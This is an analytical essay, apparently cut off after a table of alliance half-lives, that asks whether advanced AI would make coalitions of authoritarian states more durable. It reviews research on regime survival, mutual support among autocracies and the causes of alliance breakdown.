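# Would advanced AI make coalitions among authoritarian states more durable?

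## What does it mean for a coalition of authoritarian states to last?

An authoritarian coalition is a group of two or more autocracies that cooperate repeatedly on security, repression, trade or diplomacy, with or without a treaty. An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Such states arm one another, share police methods and protect one another in international bodies. Their alliances have often been short, and some failed the first time a member needed help. Whether advanced artificial intelligence would change that depends partly on what counts as lasting, which can be measured in several ways.

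### Autocracies and their kinds

At the end of 2025, 74 per cent of the world's population, about 6 billion people, lived in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, based on scores that V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, produces with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Closed autocracies such as China, North Korea and Saudi Arabia, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive, account for 28 per cent of the world's population. Another 46 per cent live in electoral autocracies such as Russia, Egypt and India, where several parties compete but without enough freedom of speech and association, or clean enough voting, for elections to be fair.

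Some countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The share of the world's population living in autocracies also depends heavily on India, which has more than 1.4 billion people. V-Dem does not consider India a borderline case, but Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), a yearly American survey of political rights and civil liberties, gives it 62 points out of 100 and rates it Partly Free. If India were not counted as an autocracy, the share would be about 56 per cent. The 92 states are also not a coalition, since many have little to do with each other and some are enemies.

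Whether a state holds elections says little about who actually runs it, so political scientists also sort autocracies by the group that controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, did this for the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. Most fall into four kinds or mixtures of them:

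- **Single-party** (their term is dominant-party): a ruling party holds control, as in China.
- **Military**: the officers hold it jointly and can restrain whichever of them is president, as in the Argentine juntas of 1976 to 1983.
- **Monarchy**: a royal family holds it, as in Saudi Arabia.
- **Personalist**: one man decides on policy and appointments, and neither party nor army can hold him back, as under Muammar Qaddafi in Libya.

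A general who has jailed his rivals in the officer corps and rules alone therefore counts as personalist, uniform or no uniform.

Every one of these rulers still needs a support base, meaning the domestic groups whose backing keeps him in office, such as a party, an army or a family. The kind of regime matters to a coalition because it determines who is committed to an agreement. An agreement with a ruling party is backed by an organisation that will probably outlast the present leader, while one with a personalist ruler may be backed by little except the ruler himself.

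### Ruler, regime and coalition

A ruler, a regime and a coalition of regimes can each last for a different length of time.

Authoritarian regimes often outlast their rulers. In 1981 Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, hoping to bring down the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the same group went on governing by the same rules. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime. Leaders were ousted after about seven years on average, half the average life of a regime. In monarchies, about 5 per cent of rulers were ousted each year, and about 2 per cent of regimes fell. In personalist dictatorships the two rates are close together, which supports the worry about promises that depend on one man.

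A regime, in this usage, is the set of written or unwritten rules that determine who can lead and whose interests the leader has to respect. More than half of the regime breakdowns in these data were followed by another autocracy rather than democracy. In the standard example, Iran in 1979, a revolution removed the Shah, and a clerical regime with an entirely different elite took his place. The number of autocracies stayed the same, but Iran's main alliance ended, because the Shah had been a close ally of the United States and the clerics were its enemies.

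The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic bloc of Algeria, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco and Tunisia, shows the reverse, that regimes can last while their coalition does nothing. According to the political scientist Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the Union went dormant within four months of its founding in the late 1980s because of an uprising in Algeria. Meetings continued until 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency. An attempt to revive the Union in 2001 collapsed after the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away, and the members next met in full in 2012. Gray is writing about how organisations become dormant, but her dates also bear on how long regimes and coalitions last. For nearly all of the eighteen years from 1994 to 2012, Qaddafi ruled Libya, Zine Ben Ali ruled Tunisia and the same dynasty ruled Morocco. The uprisings of 2011 removed Qaddafi and Ben Ali,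 but the Union still existed in name.

These durations are still related. A hazard rate is the chance that something still in existence ends within the next year. For regimes, it is about 2 per cent for monarchies, as above, and about 13 per cent for military regimes. Suppose a coalition of four needs all its member regimes to survive, the rates stay constant, and one regime's fall does not affect another's. The coalition's chance of lasting ten years is then 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 per cent, if all four are monarchies, and 0.87 to the power of 40, or about 0.4 per cent, if all four are military regimes.

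Real regimes do not fall independently, as 2011 showed, and a new regime may keep its predecessor's allies, so those numbers are not forecasts. They do give the simplest reason to think that whatever helps regimes survive also helps their coalitions last. But the Maghreb case shows that a coalition's durability depends on more than the survival of its regimes.

### The forms a coalition takes

The most formal kind of coalition is the defence treaty. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, describes its two purposes as deterring an attack and improving the odds of winning if deterrence fails. Reference works disagree about whether an alliance has to be formal. Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, favours the stricter definition but quotes a dictionary of politics that includes informal relationships. The broader definition is more useful for autocracies, since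 much of what they do for each other, such as lending money, deporting a dissident or casting a veto, needs no treaty.

Regional organisations have a secretariat, a budget and a calendar of meetings, and usually deal with trade or internal security rather than war. They are easy to count because they publish communiqués and membership lists, so researchers have probably given them more weight than their actual importance justifies.

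Looser alignments have none of that apparatus. Freedom House reports that a growing number of authoritarian regimes have banded together against civil society groups, international institutions and election monitoring. This cooperation has a shared aim but no founding date or agreed terms. The most discussed current case is the alignment of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Such alignments are hard to study because no one can formally break them. A member can violate a treaty's clauses before the treaty is due to end, which scholars call abrogation, but an alignment can weaken gradually, and observers may disagree for years about whether it has ended.

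In the last form of coalition, a strong patron state supplies several weaker clients with money, weapons or troops, as the Soviet Union did for the communist governments of Eastern Europe. The clients may have few ties among themselves. The forms overlap (the Soviet bloc also had a defence treaty), but this one depends mostly on the patron's willingness to keep supporting its clients. That support can also keep the client regimes in power. Geddes and colleagues found that the number of dominant-party dictatorships fell by about half at the end of the Cold War, and they link the rise and fall of party and military regimes to the backing that the United States and the Soviet Union had given to friendly dictators. So whether a coalition lasts can affect whether its member regimes survive, as well as the reverse.

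### Still meeting, and still helping

Coalition durability includes both how long the members keep cooperating and whether they still do so when it requires sacrifices. Most of the data come closer to measuring the first, and often show only whether the members still meet.

It can be hard to tell whether an organisation has lasted. Gray studied international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and counted one as alive only if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its stated goals. About 52 per cent passed. Around 10 per cent were effectively dead, and nearly 38 per cent were what Gray calls zombies, with open offices and semi-regular meetings but little progress. Zombies are sometimes renamed in the hope of a fresh start, and Gray counts five such changes in Central Asian cooperation over about twenty years. Standard datasets record a body like the Maghreb Union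 as existing in every year after its founding, so a researcher who measured durability that way would have counted its eighteen years of inactivity as success.

*Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. This share is higher than the tenth in the other count, probably in large part because it covers a longer period and a wider range of bodies. Both counts mix democracies with autocracies, so neither gives a base rate for authoritarian coalitions.

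Meetings still have some value, though. Gray (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that a stagnant organisation that keeps convening also keeps its legal authority, institutional memory and channels for coordination, and can use them when politics changes. Security bodies are a special case because inactivity may be what their members want. The Regional Security System in the Caribbean, founded in 1982, has done little since the 1983 invasion of Grenada apart from sending troops to occasional exercises.

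The second part of durability can be tested only when helping a partner hurts the state that helps, and war is the clearest case. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) estimates that over the past two centuries states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances that a war called upon and violated the rest. It uses updated data and alternative coding rules. The rules evidently affect the result, since Storm had described recent studies as finding a low rate of fulfilment. The estimate covers all alliances, not just those between autocracies.

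The sample may also leave out the firmest alliances, because attackers often avoid states whose allies they expect to fight. That would make alliances in general look less reliable than they are. But an alliance whose members would not fight may go untested by luck, and outsiders cannot tell it from a firm one.

Authoritarian coalitions are often tested by demands short of war. A partner may need a large loan that it will never repay, rescue from an uprising, or goods that will bring sanctions on whoever ships them. Regular summits are neither necessary nor sufficient for a coalition to meet these demands.

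### Advanced AI, and why lifespans matter

Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the work of skilled people, including analysts, officials, soldiers and researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) similarly, as AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Soldiers and police do physical work, so for questions about repression and war the definition must also include drones and robots.

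Systems in late 2026 fall short of this, but they are not far from it. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. American companies have the strongest models. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they trail the strongest by some months. An authoritarian government without its own AI industry can therefore already get capable systems, though not the best ones. China is the only autocracy with models close to the best.

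How long a coalition lasts might matter far beyond the next few decades because of lock-in. Writers on the long-term future use this term for a state of affairs in which some values or institutions are fixed for a very long time and are very hard to reverse. Lock-in need not be physically impossible to undo. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that in some central cases the people in power could change course but never do.

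The same essay lists a single dominant coalition of allied powers among the actors that could cause lock-in, and says that interference by outsiders, such as other countries, could disrupt lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a coalition much stronger than the rest of the world combined could become a world government in practice. Both possibilities require the coalition to stay together. If it splits, each former partner becomes an outsider to the others, with its own army and probably its own AI.

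Advanced AI makes a coalition of autocracies more durable if the coalition lasts longer, or holds together better under strain, than the same coalition would without AI. Whether it outlasts NATO or the average past alliance is a separate question. We also have to assume that the coalition's rivals have advanced AI, since autocracies often cooperate because they fear the same enemy, and an enemy with better AI is more frightening.

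How often a coalition fails depends on how often serious crises occur and how often members then break their promises to help. Suppose a serious crisis requires members to act in 3 per cent of years, and they fail to do so one time in three, the rate that Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found for wars. The coalition then fails in about 1 per cent of years. AI would lower that figure if it made attacks on members rarer, even if no member became a more faithful ally. It would also lower it if it made promises easier to enforce, because members would then keep them more often. But if AI halved the rate at which members break their promises and tripled the frequency of crises, the coalition would fail in about 1.5 per cent of years.

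## How do authoritarian states help one another stay in power?

A ruler can lose power to the public, which may want a different system, or to insiders, who may only want a different ruler. Other autocracies can help a ruler resist both by lending money, sending troops, handing over exiles, blocking foreign pressure, praising rigged elections and sharing repressive laws. Statistical studies suggest that this help prolongs authoritarian regimes, but mostly by protecting them from the public.

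### What the help consists of

In March 2011, other Gulf monarchies gave Bahrain's monarchy money and troops as it faced mass protests. The protests were part of the Arab Spring, a wave of uprisings across the Arab world, and raised the prospect of a constitutional monarchy. On 10 March the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a group of six monarchies that includes Saudi Arabia, promised Bahrain and Oman $10 billion each over ten years for housing and infrastructure. Some of Bahrain's share paid for 20,000 new jobs in its Interior Ministry, which gave many families a reason to want the monarchy to survive. Four days later, Saudi-led troops arrived as a GCC force. According to *Ties to the Rest* (Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz, 2017), these troops took no direct part in repressing the protesters, but their presence freed Bahraini forces to do it.

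Donors can also hold money back until a country has the kind of government they want. Saudi Arabia pledged Egypt a $4 billion loan in May 2011, after President Hosni Mubarak's fall, but delayed paying it, and its aid fell sharply once Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won the presidency in 2012. About a week after the army removed Morsi in July 2013, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates announced $12 billion in aid.

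Exiled critics are hard to silence without the help of the country they live in. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), which China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001, has an anti-terrorism office that reportedly keeps a shared blacklist. In 2010 a representative of the World Uyghur Congress, a human rights group that China calls a terrorist organization, learned that Kyrgyzstan had banned him. He went on to Kazakhstan, where officials detained him and told him that no SCO member would let him in.

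Much of this cooperation needs no organisation. Thailand handed six opposition activists over to Cambodia in 2024 and deported 40 Uyghurs to China in 2025, according to *Russia China Pillars of Authoritarianism*, an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (2026) reports that 30 governments were responsible for 126 new incidents in which critics abroad were physically attacked, detained, deported or threatened. It also describes growing coordination between the police and intelligence agencies of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda.

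Diplomatic cover weakens outside pressure. While Mubarak was still in office, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah told President Obama by phone that his country would replace American aid to Egypt if the United States withdrew it. A threat to cut the aid would then have had little force. Zimbabwe's authoritarian partners resisted calls for sanctions on Robert Mugabe's government. The leaders of Haiti's 1991 coup had few such partners, and measures authorised by the United Nations helped force them out.

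Friendly election observers can change how other governments react to fraud. After Joseph Kabila claimed victory in the Democratic Republic of Congo's 2011 election, local observers called the election fraudulent, and the United States and the European Union questioned the result. Five African regional organisations then said in a joint statement that they were satisfied with the vote, and the Americans and Europeans retreated from their criticism. *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2022) describes a similar case in the neighbouring Republic of Congo. In 2021 its government refused to accredit the Catholic Church's observers and shut down the internet, and the head of a Central African observer mission praised the election as peaceful.

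Autocracies also share legal models. An SCO convention adopts China's concept of "three evils" (terrorism, separatism and extremism) and commits members to align their laws with it and extradite suspects. The convention defines all three by the use of violence, but the blacklisting of the Uyghur representative shows how members can stretch the definition. Other laws spread without a treaty. Georgia, Hungary and Kazakhstan have copied Russian laws against "foreign agents", a label for groups that receive money or support from abroad.

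Regional organisations help rulers learn from one another because the same officials meet regularly and can compare what worked. In 2007, members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation rehearsed how they would respond if a member asked for help against a terrorist group that was about to take over the state. Smaller states now teach others as well. The EUalive news article *New report tracks deepening far-right coordination in Europe and expanding authoritarian networks* mentions Vietnam's training for young leaders of South-East Asian ruling parties and El Salvador's offer of technical help to countries that want to copy its mega-prison. Police training and sales of surveillance equipment spread similar methods.

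Cottiero and Haggard coded the activities of 67 regional organisations with mostly authoritarian members to find out how common such help is. They looked separately at the 29 whose members, on average, had never reached the usual threshold for electoral democracy.

| Activity | 29 most authoritarian | All 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty commitment to police cooperation | 83% | 54% |
| Election observers sent to a member | 69% | 48% |
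| Grants or loans to members | 66% | 57% |
| Joint military exercises | 52% | 30% |
| Military intervention in a member state | 41% | 22% |
| Treaty language against coups | 14% | 13% |

Some of these rows record what an organisation has done, and others only what its members have promised. The row on police cooperation covers treaty commitments that members may never have carried out, whereas the 12 organisations counted in the first column for military intervention had sent troops into a member state. Democracies also fund some of this work. Donors including the European Union and the United States supply 80 per cent of the budget of one of the 29 organisations, a bloc of eight countries in the Horn of Africa.

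### Whether members survive longer

The political scientist Maria Debre tested whether regimes last longer when they belong to more autocratic regional organisations. Her data cover 120 autocracies and 70 regional organisations with a political or security role, from 1946 to 2010. For each country in each year, she found the most autocratic organisation it belonged to and averaged the other members' scores on a standard scale of democracy and autocracy. She then used survival analysis to estimate how this average was related to a regime's risk of losing power, allowing for economic growth, oil wealth, the type of regime and recent upheavals in the region.

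Debre separated the 101 cases in which democracy replaced an autocracy from the 111 in which another autocracy did. Belonging to a more autocratic club lowered the risk of democratisation. In her model, regimes survived for about 70 years in clubs one standard deviation more autocratic than average, compared with about 40 years in clubs one standard deviation less autocratic than average.

A difference of that size would be substantial for a coalition. Suppose we treat 40 and 70 years as average times until democratisation, and four allied regimes face constant, independent risks. The chance that all four avoid democratisation for ten years is then about 37 per cent with the shorter average and about 56 per cent with the longer one.

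Membership made no detectable difference to the risk that another autocratic regime would take over, as can happen after a coup. Debre suggests this is because members help when they feel threatened themselves. A successful democratic uprising in one country can inspire people next door, whatever kind of autocracy governs them. Coups and palace revolts depend much more on how a particular regime works, so a monarch has little reason to think that a split among another country's generals will spread to his own family.

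Debre's example is Zimbabwe. The Southern African Development Community shielded Mugabe's regime during the election crisis of 2008, when the opposition might have taken power. It did not intervene in November 2017, when the army and members of his own party removed him. His former vice-president Emmerson Mnangagwa took over, and the ruling party stayed in power. The case is an imperfect illustration because Debre's statistics are about regimes, and the regime survived Mugabe's removal. The last row of the table fits her explanation better, since even among the 29 most authoritarian organisations, only four have treaty language against coups or other irregular changes of power.

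Debre also found no significant effect from a dominant authoritarian power in the club or from its members' wealth. This suggests that diplomatic support and legitimacy may matter more than money, although a yearly average could easily obscure a large rescue like Bahrain's.

### Whether stable regimes simply join more clubs

The causation behind these results could run the other way. Secure rulers may join more organisations, and rulers who never intended to liberalise may seek out like-minded partners. In either case, their regimes would have lasted anyway.

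Cottiero and Haggard tried to address this with a two-stage model. The first stage estimates how likely each regime is to join more authoritarian organisations. The second estimates how membership relates to later changes in the country's democracy score, using a term from the first stage to correct for the kind of regime that tends to join. It also compares each country with itself at other times, so fixed differences between, say, Jordan and Laos cannot produce the result. Their data cover 205 authoritarian regimes in 103 countries from 1951 to 2010.

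When a country's fellow members were one standard deviation more autocratic, its democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.07 points lower after one year, 0.18 after three and 0.31 after five. These changes are small, and the one-year estimate is only weakly significant. Membership is therefore also associated with gradual losses of freedom in regimes that survive, which Debre's analysis could not show because her outcome was the end of a regime.

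Two further tests make the finding more credible. When Cottiero and Haggard replaced a country's average score with that of the least authoritarian organisation it belonged to, the relationship disappeared, as expected if what matters is sharing organisations with other autocracies. It also disappeared when they studied democracies instead of autocracies. But the finding did not hold when they gave richer members more weight, which they think is because democracies hold so much of the world's wealth.

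The correction for joining is only as reliable as the first-stage model that predicts which states join. If a ruler privately decides to crack down and then joins an authoritarian club, membership may appear before the crackdown in the data, even though the club did not influence the decision.

Tansey and colleagues studied autocratic linkage, their term for the density of ties between one autocracy and all the others. They measured it by trade, migration, diplomatic missions and geographical closeness for 250 autocratic regimes between 1949 and 2008. They give several reasons why such ties might help a regime survive. Businesspeople and officers who profit from foreign partners may fear losing them if the regime falls. Partner states are less likely to punish repression, have more reason to fear that unrest will spread to them, and can share what they know about suppressing it.

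All four kinds of tie went with a lower risk of breakdown:

| One standard deviation more of | Size of that change | Fall in the risk of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with autocracies | 18.3% of GDP | 86% |
| Diplomatic ties | 4.6 per million people | 39% |
| Migration | 8.9% of population | 24% |
| Closeness to other autocracies | 186,652 km less total distance | 17% |

If a regime had a 5 per cent chance of breaking down in a given year, the estimated effect of trade would cut it to about 0.7 per cent. That effect is suspiciously large, and reverse causation is most likely for trade, because a regime that has lasted for decades has had more time to build up commerce. Tansey and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with ties measured several years earlier. The trade result held for ties measured up to four years earlier, but not five. The result for diplomatic ties disappeared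 at two years.

Migration and distance are better evidence than trade. Staying in power does not change a country's location, and there is no obvious reason why it would make citizens increasingly prefer to migrate to other autocracies. Both results held at every lag but are much smaller than the trade result. They probably give a better idea of how much linkage itself contributes, although neighbouring autocracies may also resemble one another in ways that the models leave out.

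Neither study shows that China and Russia consistently help other authoritarian governments stay in power. Tansey and colleagues found no clear stabilising effect from ties to the two countries, and trade with them was associated with a higher risk of regime breakdown. Cottiero and Haggard found that sharing more organisation memberships with Russia was associated with lower democracy scores three and five years later, while sharing more with China was associated with higher scores.

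So the objection about joining explains some of the pattern but probably not all of it. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that these studies measure how long regimes last or how repressive they become, not how long their coalitions last. Their data also end by 2010, before the Arab Spring and well before today's AI systems.

### Counting events since 2024

The Authoritarian Collaboration Index covers events from January 2024 onwards. Action for Democracy, an American non-profit, published it in March 2026 with about 72,000 events. Its researchers used language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to find cases of cooperation in public sources and sort them into seven categories: money, diplomacy and legislation, network-building, propaganda, military and technical help, information sharing, and the repression of critics abroad. An update in October drew on more than 600 million articles,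 press releases and other documents in over 100 languages.

Russia took part in 28.6 per cent of the events and China in 23.9 per cent, followed by Iran with 12.4 and Turkey with 12.3. The shares of the ten most active countries add up to about 124 per cent, so the same event must often count for several countries. Russia, China or both therefore took part in at most 52.5 per cent of the events, and in fewer if the two often acted together. Reports on the index, including To Vima's, put this share at more than half by adding the two countries' figures, which counts any event involving both twice.

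The index shows who deals with whom, how often and through which channels. It also suggests that some of this cooperation has become routine. *As Democracy Falters Worldwide, Authoritarians are Winning* (2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, quotes the team behind the index as saying that regular forums "lower the transaction costs of cooperation". Officials who already know each other can arrange the next loan or extradition more easily. That is a plausible reason for cooperation to continue, at least while it demands little of the states involved.

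A count of events is much weaker evidence about durability. It covers less than three years, so it cannot show how cooperation holds up over decades. Meetings are also far more common than rescues, with diplomacy and legislation making up 40.6 per cent of Russia's events and police repression 2.9 per cent. If each event counts once, a friendly visit adds as much to the total as a loan that saves a government. The count also depends on press coverage, and journalists write more about Beijing and Moscow than about two small neighbours whose police quietly exchange prisoners.

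The index's most serious gap is that it may miss refusals. An ally that declines to send troops may leave no event to count, although we would learn more about the coalition from that refusal than from a dozen summits. The zombie organisations that Gray studied could score fairly well on the index because they still meet. The index also includes ties with parties inside democracies, such as the far-right Alternative for Germany, so its total does not measure only cooperation between authoritarian states. Domonkos Kovacs, who leads the project, told EUalive that these actors had not yet formed a single bloc.

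### Self-interest and how far it goes

Autocracies may help one another without caring whether autocracy spreads, and the studies do not depend on rulers wanting to spread it. Debre assumes that authoritarian rulers mainly want to prevent regime change, not to promote their system abroad, and her results are compatible with pure self-interest.

Saudi conduct during the Arab Spring fits that view. The kingdom supported the rulers of Bahrain, Egypt and Yemen, but it gave Tunisia's ruler no comparable help, backed international military action against Libya's ruler and supported the armed opposition in Syria. Tansey and colleagues found that ties to Saudi Arabia predicted most of these choices. Bahrain's trade with the kingdom was worth more than 40 per cent of its GDP, while Libya and Tunisia had weak ties. Syria was the exception. It had fairly strong ties to the kingdom, but the Saudi government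 wanted its ruler gone. The rulers of Egypt and Yemen fell despite Saudi support.

Whether self-interest makes a coalition fragile depends on what the members ask of each other. IFES, an American organisation that supports elections, distinguishes coordination, which includes self-enforcing agreements, from harder forms of cooperation in which a party has reason to defect. Blacklisting each other's exiles is close to the first kind, because it takes little effort and a government that stops doing it may lose the same help from the others. A large subsidy or a war is closer to the second, because each member would prefer that the others pay or fight.

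The evidence that autocracies help one another is strongest for threats they share, and much of the help requires little sacrifice. It is a weaker guide to what happens when their interests conflict. *The rise of authoritarian cooperation*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the grouping of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "transactional, leaderless, and riven by competing interests". Even the GCC, which had acted quickly in Bahrain, could not agree when Saudi Arabia turned against fellow member Qatar in 2017. Kuwait and Oman stayed neutral, and Saudi Arabia had to impose its sanctions outside the organisation.

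## What makes alliances between authoritarian states break?

The Gulf monarchies that rescued Bahrain together in 2011 split over Qatar six years later, although the same families still ruled all of them. Alliances mostly break because something has changed since the members signed. One member may have grown stronger or weaker, changed its system of rule or found another partner. Democracies go through these changes too, but an authoritarian ruler usually faces fewer obstacles at home to leaving an alliance. The evidence, which mostly concerns formal military alliances between two countries, supports this explanation fairly well, although scholars still disagree about whether autocracies are worse allies than democracies when war comes.

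### Promises that no one can enforce

A commitment problem arises when a bargain would benefit both sides but fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. Suppose ruler A wants a naval base in ruler B's country, and offers in return to send troops if B ever faces an uprising. The base is worth 10 to A, and hosting it would leave B worse off by 4. The troops would be worth 12 to B, and sending them would leave A worse off by 8. Both rulers would gain from the exchange, A by 2 and B by 8. But by the time the uprising comes, A already has the base. Unless B can take it back, sending the troops would leave A worse off by 8 with nothing in return. If B expects this, he will refuse the deal.

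Two companies could solve this problem with a contract, because a court would make the one that broke it pay. Rulers have no such court above them. International law requires states to keep their treaties in good faith, but a government can argue that circumstances have changed so fundamentally that a treaty no longer binds it. *Pride and Perseverance* (Leonhardsen, 2020) examines Russia's use of this argument in three episodes between 1870 and 1950, a period that spans tsarist and communist rule.

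Without a court to enforce his promise, A will keep it only if he would lose more than 8 by breaking it. The obvious loss is B's future cooperation. Suppose this is worth 1 a year to A while he stays in power. If he has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, he can expect about nine more years of it, so he sends the troops. If his chance is only 80 per cent, he can expect about four, so he does not. An insecure ruler can therefore be a poor partner even if he was sincere when he signed. A ruling party has more reason to keep its word, since it can expect to keep benefiting after its present leader has gone.

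Domestic rules can also deter leaders from breaking promises. A democratic leader may need parliament's consent to change a treaty, and voters may punish one who looks untrustworthy or incompetent. Some autocracies have weaker constraints of this kind. Senior Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, which he did not personally control. Officials who can remove a leader can also punish him for deserting an ally, if they value the alliance. Almost no one can do this to a personalist ruler who runs the police himself and has filled the top posts with people who would lose power if he did.

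### How 304 alliances ended

*Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), a working paper by the political scientists Leeds and Savun, tracks 304 alliances that pairs of states formed between 1816 and 1989. The sample includes written promises to fight alongside an ally, to stay neutral or to consult in a crisis, but excludes pure non-aggression pacts. About 64 per cent of the alliances had no democratic member, 29 per cent had one and 7 per cent had two.

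| How the alliance ended | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Violation: a member broke a major term or left early | 105 | 8.8 years |
| Renegotiation: the members agreed on different military obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
| Fulfilment: it ran until its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 years |
| Lost independence: an outside power took over a member | 33 | 11.2 years |
| Still running in 2001, or replaced by one with the same main obligations | 44 | not counted |

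Violation was the most common ending, at just over a third of the total. Violations include extreme cases such as Germany's annexation of its ally Austria in 1938. Leeds and Savun attribute the end of Austria's alliance with Hungary and Italy, however, to Austria's loss of independence.

Leeds and Savun report that the alliances that had ended lasted an average of 9.3 years, although the four averages in the table work out to about 10.5 years. Both figures understate how long alliances last because they exclude those still in force in 2001.

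Leeds and Savun call an ending premature if it came through violation or renegotiation, as it did for 180 of the 304 alliances. The category therefore includes friendly revisions as well as broken promises. *Holding Hands While Parting Ways*, a University of Maryland dissertation on alliances between 1945 and 2001, treats renegotiation as a way for dissatisfied members to find an arrangement that can endure. Renegotiation can also weaken an alliance's obligations, as it did in 39 of Leeds and Savun's 75 cases.

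### What had changed since they signed

Leeds and Savun wanted to know what had changed before these endings. For every year of each alliance, they checked for four developments:

- **A power shift:** either member's share of world power, on a standard index of national capabilities, had risen or fallen by more than 10 per cent since the alliance began.
- **New institutions:** either member had moved at least two points on an 11-point scale of democracy or of autocracy since then.
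- **Less outside threat:** the combined power of the states that a member had reason to fear had dropped by more than 30 per cent since then.
- **A new outside alliance:** either member had signed an alliance with another country that year.

Leeds and Savun then estimated how much each one raised an alliance's risk of ending, or hazard rate. These are relative increases, so an 88 per cent rise turns a risk of 5 per cent a year into 9.4 per cent. Leeds and Savun report the increases for premature endings directly. The figures in the other two columns are calculated from the coefficients in their separate models of violation and renegotiation.

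| Change | Any premature ending | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shift | +88% | +154% | no clear effect |
| New institutions | +53% | +76% | no clear effect |
| Less outside threat | +62% | no clear effect | +67%, weak evidence |
| New outside alliance | +226% | +119% | +520% |

Power shifts and new institutions look more dangerous to alliances when we count only violations and leave out renegotiations. A new outside alliance is still associated with violation, but its very large overall effect comes mostly from renegotiation.

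An alliance can weaken when a member gains or loses power. A member that has become weaker is less useful in a war, while one that has become stronger may no longer need help and may resent having to coordinate its policy. Leeds and Savun use a low threshold for counting a change in power. A country with 5 per cent of world power crosses it on reaching 5.6 per cent, and most countries probably move at least that far over several decades. They reached the same conclusion with thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent. But their measure treats a member that has grown by 11 per cent the same as one that has tripled its power, so it cannot show how much worse a very large shift would be. That matters because AI could make some members much stronger than others.

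In 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later fought each other, according to Phillips and Wolford's *Replication Data for: Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*. They use a formal model of shifting power within a coalition to explain why some coalitions last and others do not. But not all of these coalitions were made up of authoritarian states, and the winners had just defeated the enemy that brought them together.

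The evidence that allies drift apart once a shared enemy weakens is less solid than the 62 per cent figure suggests. The result is statistically significant with the 30 per cent threshold but not with the others that Leeds and Savun tried, and it does not clearly appear for violations alone. They regard their measure of threat as approximate and noisy, which might explain why the result is inconsistent. The abstract of the published version, *Terminating Alliances* (2007), gives power shifts, new institutions and new outside alliances as examples of what leads states to abandon an ally opportunistically, and does not mention a fall in threat. All the percentages above come from the working paper.

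The figure for new outside alliances has a different problem, because the new alliance may be a result of the old one's decline. A ruler who already plans to leave has good reason to find another partner first. Leeds and Savun think their estimate reflects both this and the effect of having an alternative partner, and they call its size "probably misleading".

New institutions do not automatically end an alliance either. The Bolsheviks renounced Russia's alliances in 1917, but in 1991 the new Russian government promised to honour the Soviet Union's agreements. Leeds and Savun record an alliance as ending after a revolution only if the new government makes its change of policy explicit, so the 53 per cent increase does not come from assuming that revolutions end alliances. Alliances can also fail without a revolution, as China and the Soviet Union's did while communist parties ruled both countries.

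Leeds and Savun found that an alliance between a major and a minor power had a 59 per cent lower risk of violation than one between two major or two minor powers. One explanation is that the strong state provides security and gets something different in return, such as bases or political support, so each side would lose something it could not easily replace. Agreements that also covered non-military matters, such as trade, had a 62 per cent lower risk. Both results suggest that a coalition may last longer if a patron both arms and trades with several clients than if a group of equals has only a defence pact. But states that are already friendly may be more likely to include trade in their agreements, and Leeds and Savun could not separate the effect of the terms from the reasons for choosing them.

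Other safeguards did not work as expected. Formal ratification made no detectable difference to the risk of violation, which weakens the case that domestic law holds leaders to their treaties. Each step up a three-level scale of peacetime military coordination was associated with roughly double the risk of violation. Ambitious plans for coordination may give allies more to disagree about. Syria and Libya, for example, planned complete military integration in 1980, but their alliance quickly failed because they disagreed about how to carry it out.

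### How much difference the changes make

The method Leeds and Savun used estimates how much each change multiplies the hazard rate, but not the rate itself, so a worked example needs an assumed starting rate. Suppose an alliance has a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year. Its half-life, the time by which half of a large group of such alliances would have ended prematurely, is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the hazard rate.

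| Since the alliance began | Hazard per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0% | 13.9 years |
| New institutions | 7.7% | 9.1 years |
| Power shift | 9.4% | 7.4 years |
| Both | 14.4% | 4.8 years |

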